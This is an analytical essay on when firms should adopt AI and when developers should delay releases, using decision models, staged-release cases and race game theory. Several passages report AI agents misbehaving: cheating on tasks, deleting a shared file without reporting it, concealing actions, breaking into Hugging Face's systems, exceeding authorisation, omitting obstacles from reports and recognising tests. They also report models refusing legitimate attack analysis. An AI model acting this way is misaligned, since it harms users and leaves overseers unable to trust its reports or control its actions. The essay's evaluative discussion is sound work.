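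Tewari accounts for competition by subtracting a loss of customers' business from the value of the two choices that involve delay, running a pilot and waiting. With the original numbers, a firm should deploy now if that loss would be more than about 0.19.

The model leaves out what a firm can learn from other firms' failures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system has a hidden failure mode, which costs a firm 1.5 when it deploys. If the failure mode exists, there is a probability q that it surfaces elsewhere during the year and the developer fixes it. Deploying now is then worth 0.64 and waiting is worth about 0.61 + 0.07q, so waiting is better if q is above 0.44. A pilot is still the best choice, because it is worth at least 0.91 and a firm running one also hears about other firms' failures.

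The calculation also leaves out harm to third parties. If the same failure also caused the firm's customers a loss of 1.5, and that loss were counted, waiting would be better than deploying even with q at zero (0.54 against 0.49). In the same case, a firm that considered only its own gains and losses would choose deploying over waiting.

### Are firms actually waiting?

Tewari cites one study that suggests firms are waiting. *Awaiting the prompt?* (2026), a working paper by Priyank Gandhi and four colleagues, compares firms by how exposed their workforces are to generative AI. According to Tewari, the more exposed firms reduced investment after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and the paper attributes this to uncertainty and the option to wait. A downturn that affected all firms equally could not produce this result.

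A shock that hit AI-exposed firms harder than others could also explain their lower investment. Software companies are probably among the most exposed, and many were cutting back in 2023 anyway, as interest rates rose and pandemic demand faded. A firm that expected to employ fewer people would need fewer offices and computers, whether or not it was waiting for anything.

Borrowing became more expensive for these firms too. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, studied US corporate bonds from 2021 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, firms paid nearly 0.08 percentage points more in interest than similar firms whose exposure to AI was one standard deviation lower. That is about $800,000 a year on $1 billion of debt, which seems too little to explain much of a fall in investment. The study gives some support to the waiting explanation, because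 analysts disagreed more about exposed firms' prospects and option prices implied a wider range of outcomes.

If firms were waiting, their investment should recover as they learn more. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) found that firms whose share prices were more sensitive to AI later increased their capital spending by roughly 10% more for each standard deviation of sensitivity, in quarters ending between October 2025 and June 2026. This isn't clear evidence of a recovery, because a firm whose shares move with AI may sell chips or data-centre space. An economist quoted in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (Moore, 2026) said in October that mainstream American companies were pulling back on AI spending. Both could be true if AI suppliers are investing heavily while their customers hesitate.

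Surveys suggest that most firms have done something closer to a pilot than to full adoption or waiting. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 executives, which found that adoption was widespread but shallow, mostly in the form of subscriptions. According to the survey's *AI Survey Appendix*, the median firm expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, and the mean was $8.3 million. Median revenue was $46 million, so a typical firm is spending less than 0.1% of its revenue on AI. It can cancel a subscription at little cost, so it has almost no reason to delay one. The option value of waiting applies to the larger decision to reorganise work around AI.

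Executives in this survey reported that AI investment had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025, and expected 3.0% in 2026. But 90% of executives reported no gain, according to Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). If both figures described the same firms, the remaining 10% would have gained 18% on average, so the surveys were probably measuring different things. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which covers nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that over 90% of firms saw no effect of AI on headcount over three years, according to AI News (2026).

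Some firms are cutting jobs before they have seen any gain in productivity. This is risky because cancelling software is much easier than rehiring experienced staff.

### Firms that changed their minds

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again. Within a month of launch it could count the conversations the assistant had handled, but it took longer to recognise the decline in quality, so a short trial judged on cost would have missed the problem.

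Commonwealth Bank of Australia committed itself to job cuts before establishing how a new AI system affected its staff's workload. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced the number of calls reaching staff. The employees' union said that calls were rising and that managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that its assessment had been inadequate and reversed the cuts, which it could still do because only a few weeks had passed.

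McDonald's stopped much more easily. In 2024 it ended a test of AI order-taking that it had run with IBM at more than 100 American drive-throughs. These were fewer than 1% of its over 13,000 restaurants in the country, so it had nothing to reverse at the others.

Companies seem to abandon AI pilots often. According to a 2025 article on the financial site GulfBase, the share of companies abandoning most of their AI pilots had risen to 42%. This may mean that firms chose poor projects, but if they are using pilots to decide whether to adopt AI, they should abandon some of them.

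### Getting the information sooner

Sometimes an adopter can get the information it needs this year instead of waiting for it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, publishes results from 17 safety tests. One of them measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios several times and averages the share of runs in which it cheats.

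| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An adopter that checked only whether the agent completed its task would have counted this as a success.

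With differences this large, choosing another model may reduce risk more than waiting does. Suppose the insurer could lower its chance of getting an unsafe system from 0.3 to 0.1 by choosing a different model at the same price. Deploying now would be worth

0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 60 − 100 = 74

instead of 22. With 20 of lost profit from a year's delay, waiting would then not be worthwhile even at q = 1.

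Cheaper models may be more likely to cheat. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in the cheating test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The insurer could use the tracker to rule out the worst models, but it would still need to test the rest on its own claims, because a cheating rate isn't the probability that a system will wrongly reject claims, and rankings may differ between kinds of work.

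An insurer could plan those tests using METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public list of 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. The list doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but it is a reason to check an agent's actions as well as its own account of them.

### Loosening supervision in stages

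In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

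These stages let patients get treatment while evidence is gathered, and remove the protection of advance approval only when there is some evidence that failures are uncommon. If a certain failure doesn't occur among the first 100 patients, one can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 3% of patients. After 500 patients without that failure, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Rare failures could still go unnoticed, but that is easier to accept for acne creams than for heart drugs.

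The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla lasts 12 months unless the parties extend it, so the state must decide by then whether to continue. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs. This gives the company a reason to care about harm to patients, which Tewari's model leaves out.

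The insurer could do something similar, with staff checking every decision the system made on a small sample of claims. Suppose such a pilot took three months, cost 5 to run and 5 in lost profit, and had a 60% chance of exposing a hidden failure. It would be worth

(22 + 48 × 0.6)/1.1^0.25 − 10 = 39.6.

Waiting a year for the same 60% chance of exposing the failure would be worth 26.2, compared with 22 for deploying now. The pilot would be better than deploying now even if its chance of exposing the failure were only 23%, while waiting a year would need a 50% chance.

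### What an adopter needs to ask

An organisation should consider what it couldn't recover if it deployed now and had to stop in a year. If it would lose only a few months of subscription fees, it can start using the system without estimating q. Dismissing staff, discarding software or harming customers is harder to undo, and the organisation should count losses to other people as well as its own.

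If those losses are large, the organisation needs to know how large the losses from a delay would be, again including those to the people who would benefit from the system. It can then work out its break-even q, as the insurer did.

To judge whether the real q is likely to be higher than that, the organisation should try to name others that use the same system for similar work, and say how it would hear about their failures and who would find the cause. If it can't, q is probably low and waiting is unlikely to help.

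A published test or a supervised pilot might provide the same information sooner, depending on the kind of failure. Wrongly rejected claims should show up within weeks if someone checks them, but a gradual loss of staff expertise would not.

The organisation should also decide in advance what result would make it stop, and by what date.

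## What does a developer gain by holding back a new model?

By holding back a new model, a frontier developer can test it for longer, give others time to prepare for it, or watch what goes wrong with a rival's model. An insurer can try a model on a few claims before relying on it, but a frontier developer's release generally puts the model in front of millions of people at once, including some who want to misuse it.

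Watching rivals is probably the least valuable use of a delay. Assuming again that a hidden failure takes a year on average to surface, a four-week delay gives only a 7% chance of seeing it in a rival's model first. The company with the most capable model may have no comparable model to watch. In the cases below, developers said they held back models to run more tests or limit misuse.

### Which releases can be undone?

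A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall open weights. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. The company began reversing the update three days later, but it could not undo the effects of any bad advice people had already followed.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time that summer (PhoneArena, *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, 2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). OpenAI published the weights that August. It had first tested what happened when someone retrained the model to behave badly (Commey, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). This test matters especially for open weights because anyone who downloads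 them can try to remove the safeguards.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a flaw that does damage of 10 a month, counting harm to everyone. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after two months, the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the weights are public and people use them for two years, it is 0.1 × 240 = 24. A month of extra testing that has a 50% chance of catching the flaw would reduce the expected loss by 1 if the model is hosted and by 12 if the weights are public. If the month's delay causes a loss of 5, the test is worth running only for public weights.

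In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail safety tests. If a model's weights were open, a government would have to act before the release.

Delaying a release protects people only from what outside users would do with the model, which can still do harm while its developer is testing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of the models involved was unreleased, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026).

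### GPT-2 and the case for early release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only the smallest of four versions. It published the next two in May and August and the largest in November. This became the standard example of staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps and checks for problems between them.

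While OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, it and its research partners studied the risk of releasing it. Readers rated the credibility of the largest version's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest, which was already public. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text. By November 2019 it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

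Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and complained that other researchers couldn't check its work. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI therefore withheld very little during its last eleven weeks of delay. The copy caused no obvious harm, so the lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay worked.

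OpenAI later argued for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of steadily more capable models so that the company and the public can learn while mistakes still do little harm. Gans's theory supports this kind of learning by doing when a release is reversible. For example, the flattering ChatGPT update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, and the company recognised the problem only after the full release. However, some testers had felt that something was slightly off, so OpenAI might have caught the problem earlier by taking them more seriously.

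The argument depends on weak models having the same failures as strong ones. Suppose a failure would do damage of 1, 3 and 9 in three successive models, and each release has a 50% chance of exposing it in time to fix the next model. Releasing all three leads to an expected loss of

1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.75,

while releasing only the last leads to a loss of 9. But if the failure first appears in the third model, the loss is 9 either way, and the two earlier releases may have made everyone more confident than they should be.

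In March 2025, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as caution out of proportion to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected that GPT-2's staged release had itself been iterative. He worried that OpenAI was setting a burden of proof under which it would slow down only for overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Critics also say that early releases push rivals to hurry.

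### What did OpenAI's delays in 2026 change?

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the company's safety policy, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

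OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. On 3 September a limited set of organisations got access, and paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most powerful hacking abilities stayed restricted to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, because its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. These results compare Astra with an older model rather than with its own early August version, so they can't show how much the extra weeks improved it.

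The clearest example of a developer holding back a finished model is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Astra did worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting what it had done.

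OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so users waited about two to seven weeks longer for an improved model. The delay did them little harm because they had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and it kept them from using a model that was worse in two important ways.

It is less clear whether the replacement solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is close to one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. However, it cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests.

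Outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra provides the best evidence that developers can use the time before a release to improve a model. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, got access on 26 October and tested whether the model would help someone evade the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and a week later OpenAI supplied a new version that refused 100% (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

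Finding and fixing a real weakness in the model took less than three weeks. SecureBio ran the same test before and after, so the improvement is easy to attribute to the fix. Its practical effect is harder to judge because the versions with all the filters switched on had refused every request from the start. The fix matters only if someone gets around the filters or OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer. OpenAI also knew which test the model had failed, and a perfect score on that test doesn't guarantee refusals elsewhere.

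### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, mainly to give defenders time. It limited access to participants in Project Glasswing, organisations that maintain important software and could use the model to find and fix flaws in it. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the programme.

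Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month or so, the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. These fixes are the clearest benefit of the head start, since Mozilla made them before the public could use the model. Nobody can tell how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have found.

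Volunteer-run software did worse. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source projects had fixed only 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic gives three reasons: it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, some fixes go unannounced, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Anthropic also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. That is hard to reconcile with 75 fixes out of 530 reports, unless most of the reports were only a few days old or many fixes went uncounted. The average may cover only the flaws that maintainers had already fixed, and so leave out those that take longer.

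In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's reason was that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers. That is sensible, but it meant outsiders had to take much of the evidence for the delay on trust.

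*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review by Epoch AI, falls between the two positions. It found that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. This supports keeping the model from attackers more than the claim that defenders needed Mythos in particular. Companies had already used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

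Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay of about two months therefore gave Anthropic time to work on safeguards and gave defenders a head start. Anthropic could still withdraw the model because it runs on Anthropic's own service.

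### Will the defenders finish first?

A head start helps a defender who finishes the repairs before attackers get a similar model. Commey calculates the chance of this by assuming that defenders finish at a constant rate of μ a year and that skilled attackers get a substitute at a rate of λ a year, perhaps by stealing a model, copying one or using a foreign release. The calculation also assumes that the developer releases its model to everyone after a time τ.

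The chance that the defenders finish around time t is μe^(−μt) × dt, and the chance that the attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the head start, from 0 to τ, gives

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction at the front is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes within the head start.

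If defenders need six months on average, μ is 2. Commey's illustrative value for λ is 0.95, so attackers need a little over a year. A three-month head start then succeeds with probability

2/2.95 × (1 − e^(−2.95 × 0.25)) = 0.68 × 0.52 = 0.35.

| Head start | Defenders need six months on average | Defenders need three months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 57% |
| 6 months | 52% | 74% |
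| 12 months | 64% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 68% | 81% |

With a three-month head start, defenders have a 35% chance of success. Halving the time they need raises that to 57%, while doubling the head start raises it only to 52%. A developer might therefore do more good by paying for maintainers than by waiting another three months. Short head starts fail mostly because defenders run out of time. Even with no attackers, defenders who need six months on average have only a 39% chance of finishing within three.

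Glasswing's figures suggest six months is a reasonable guess for open-source software. If the 530 reports were a month old on average, fixing 14% of them in that time implies that a fix takes about six and a half months on average. Unannounced fixes would shorten this estimate, but users also need time to install each fix. By Commey's formula, a two-month head start would then succeed about 26% of the time. The real chance was probably higher, because attackers did not get an unrestricted model in June.

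### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model from everyone delays some groups more than others. In Commey's illustration, skilled attackers without access find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, and defenders at a rate of 0.70. After a year of restriction, the attackers have a 61% chance of having found one (1 − e^(−0.95)) and the defenders a 50% chance (1 − e^(−0.70)). An immediate release would have raised the attackers' chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. Restriction therefore gives skilled attackers a relative advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

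The developer may still have reasons to hold the model back. A third group, opportunistic attackers, has little skill and almost no other way to get a comparable model, so a release would raise their chance of access by nearly 100 percentage points. The developer also can't take back published weights, and the model may be more useful for attack than for defence.

Commey combines these effects in a numerical model of four policies. Each score below is the benefit to society minus the harm, and only the differences between scores matter. The last column gives the share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which each policy does best.

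| Policy | Score with Commey's main assumptions | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.07 | 31% |
| Open weights with safeguards immediately | −1.11 | 44% |
| Hosted or restricted access only | −1.46 | 18% |
| Open weights with few restrictions immediately | −1.96 | 7% |

The shares are not probabilities. Restricted access is best in 32% of combinations when Commey lets the assumptions vary more widely, and in 8% when they vary less. Nobody has measured how quickly attackers or defenders find substitutes. Commey's ranking is therefore weak evidence for any policy, but the model is useful for working out what a developer would need to know.

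Restrictions can also hamper defenders who already have access. After the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack material. The company finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself. The safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra may also limit some security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

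A developer's own interests are also an unreliable guide to when it should release a model. Restricting access protects the developer's subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer, so the developer may restrict a model for too long. If the developer profits from wide adoption while others suffer the misuse, it may publish the weights too soon.

### How long should a head start last?

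*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that chooses how many weeks to give a new model to defenders alone. During that time, attackers must use the previous generation. Defenders have to find a flaw, then build, test and ship a fix, which users take nine weeks to install. Attackers need fewer steps and can also learn about a flaw from the published fix. Each attempt at a step takes a week, and its chance of success depends on which model that side has.

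Giving both sides a better model at the same time barely helps the defenders. As both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks rise from 0.27 to 0.34 per week, while the defenders' total losses fall only from 13.8 to 13.2, where one unit is the damage from a week's attack on a flaw that nobody has fixed. Both sides work faster, but the attackers are ready sooner and users install fixes no faster than before.

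Giving defenders a head start helps much more. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start lasts 24 weeks and reduces the defenders' losses by 3.48. Each week of delay carries a penalty of 0.05, or 1.2 in total, which leaves a net gain of about 2.3. Keeping attackers a generation behind for all 48 weeks of the game would reduce losses by 3.75, but the penalty would rise to 2.4.

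A finite head start is best here because most of the protection comes early, while the total loss from delay keeps growing. If delay caused no loss, there would be no reason to end the head start. If the loss were more than about 0.15 a week, a 24-week head start would be worse than none, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile.

Landolt and colleagues got the probabilities in the model by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who read test results and estimated how often each step would succeed. For example, the simulated experts put an attacker's weekly chance of turning a known flaw into a working attack at 14% with Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview. When the researchers varied the estimates at random to reflect the experts' disagreements, some head start was still best in 80% to 95% of cases.

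This check probably understates the uncertainty, because five roles played by one AI model are likely to share its mistakes. However, the conclusion that a head start helps defenders depends little on the exact estimates, since delaying attackers can only help defenders in this model of attack and defense.

The recommended length of the head start is much less certain. It falls from 24 weeks to 12 if there is one flaw to fix instead of two. No public data exist on the cost of delay, so Landolt and colleagues chose a value instead of estimating one, and they took it from the range in which a finite head start is best.

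They also assume that attackers stay a generation behind until the developer releases the model. If skilled attackers find substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, they would have about a 35% chance of finding one within 24 weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 24-week head start falls within that range, so another company could end it by publishing a similar model.

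## Why do AI developers race when they would prefer to wait together?

A developer that delays a model gives its rivals time to catch up. The heads of two leading companies have said they would like to slow down, but only if the others do too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and tries to explain why agreement is so hard.

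In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because people could have learned little about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He thinks they can learn much more from today's models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

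In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Six weeks is about half the lead of a company that is three months ahead.

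Some critics want a much longer halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the negotiations failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the field in order to raise its safety standards, because leading also pushes rivals to build more capable models faster.

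Others reject a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, cite Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tyler Cowen for versions of the argument that rivals would continue development anyway. They also cite Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. An analysis from Fudan University describes an earlier Anthropic proposal as part of a strategy to strengthen the company's market position. Amodei calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

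### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals that could each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The first to deploy pays a sunk cost, I. With probability π the system is safe and the first mover wins the whole prize, V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each rival D, whichever of them caused it. Deploying first is worth

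πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while letting the rival deploy first is worth

−(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a firm compares them. Going first is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose I is 1, π is 80% and D is 20. Each firm would rather go first than let the other go first once the prize V exceeds 1/0.8 = 1.25. But if the alternative is that nobody deploys, which is worth 0, going first is worthwhile only when 0.8V − 4 − 1 > 0, or V > 6.25. Counting both firms' losses, deployment is worthwhile only when 0.8V − 8 − 1 > 0, or V > 11.25.

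| Prize | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Both firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.2 | −4.0 | −8.2 |
| 3 | −2.6 | −4.0 | −6.6 |
| 8 | 1.4 | −4.0 | −2.6 |
| 12 | 4.6 | −4.0 | 0.6 |

Tan calls the range from 1.25 to 6.25 the "suicide region" because firms in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the lower limit would stay at 1.25 and the upper limit would rise to 51.25. Tan contrasts this race, in which holding back gives no protection, with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds back its missiles can expect to survive if its enemy does the same, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

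### Is the rival really about to deploy?

Tan's result holds only if each firm is sure that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. At a prize of 3, a firm then gets −2.6 if it deploys first and −4 if it waits, so it deploys. If the rival would also wait, waiting yields 0 instead of −4, and the firm should wait.

Let p be the chance that the rival deploys. Waiting has an expected payoff of −4p, so going first is better only if p is above 0.65. If the loss from a catastrophe is 200 instead of 20, p has to be above 0.965. The size of the catastrophe drops out of the comparison only when the rival is certain to deploy. If there is any real doubt about that, a worse catastrophe strengthens the case for waiting.

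Tan accepts that the model describes a race already under way. Tan also discusses a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which looks at the choice before a race begins. It finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm outweighs the advantage of going first.

Trust alone does not always prevent a race. At a prize of 8, a firm gains 1.4 by deploying first even if its rival would have waited forever. Both firms would be better off if neither deployed than if they raced, but each would want to break an agreement to wait. Amodei's remark about enforcement matters most in this case.

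Recent events suggest that p is well below 1, at least over a few weeks. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed its training run, though no rival had promised to wait. A developer that slows down may also slow its rivals. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. This effect is smaller if, as Moonshot claims, Chinese companies' progress comes mainly from their own designs.

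Tan also assumes that the winner takes everything. If the loser keeps a share S of the prize, going first is better only when (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I. A 25% share raises the prize at which firms deploy from 1.25 to 2.5, and a 44% share raises it to 11.25, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for both firms together. Today's developers don't take everything, since rivals often match their models within months. But Tan's assumption is about a future system powerful enough to give its owner lasting dominance, and nobody has evidence of how large the loser's share would be then.

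Heavy liability could have the same effect as sharing the prize. A firm that stood to lose an extra 40 if its system proved unsafe would also wait until the prize reached 11.25. Tan concedes that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe in advance, but a smaller sum would still delay deployment somewhat.

### What if waiting together makes the technology safer?

In Tan's model, safety improves with time, but a firm compares going first with going second on the same day, so it doesn't consider what both would gain by waiting. In a 2022 working paper that Fudenberg and Koh cite, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study a race in which waiting allows further learning.

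Tan's numbers can show how much this might matter. With a prize of 8 again, each firm would expect −1.3 from racing today. Suppose instead that both wait a year and then have an even chance of going first. If safety research during that year cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, each would expect 1.0 in today's money (at a discount rate of 10%).

Waiting together is clearly better than racing, but a firm that was sure it could deploy first today would get a payoff of 1.4, so it would be tempted to break an agreement to wait. That temptation disappears only if the year of waiting cuts the risk to below about 8%. Safety research can therefore make the agreement easier to keep, as well as making the technology safer, but it has to progress quickly.

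### When each developer trusts itself most

A developer may race because it thinks a rival's system would be more dangerous than its own. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the developer's estimates of the two systems' chances of being safe. If D is 20 and a firm puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 75%, the premium is 20 × 0.05 = 1. This covers the cost of deployment, so the firm would go first even if the prize were worth nothing.

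Here a larger potential catastrophe speeds up the race. If D were 200, a difference of half a percentage point would be enough. Both firms may reason this way, although they can't both be the safer one. Tan attributes this reasoning to Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but his argument about authoritarian states is similar.

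Tan links the saviour premium to the "unilateralist's curse", which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. The curse arises when several well-meaning people can each take the same action alone, so the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, even if there is no rivalry between them.

Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to publish the weights of a similar model, and publication would be harmful. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If they agreed to follow the majority, the chance would fall to about 1%. Both figures assume that the developers' mistakes are independent. If they rely on the same tests, they could all be wrong together, and a vote would help much less. Competition law may also make such an agreement difficult. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination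 between companies are legally difficult without government support.

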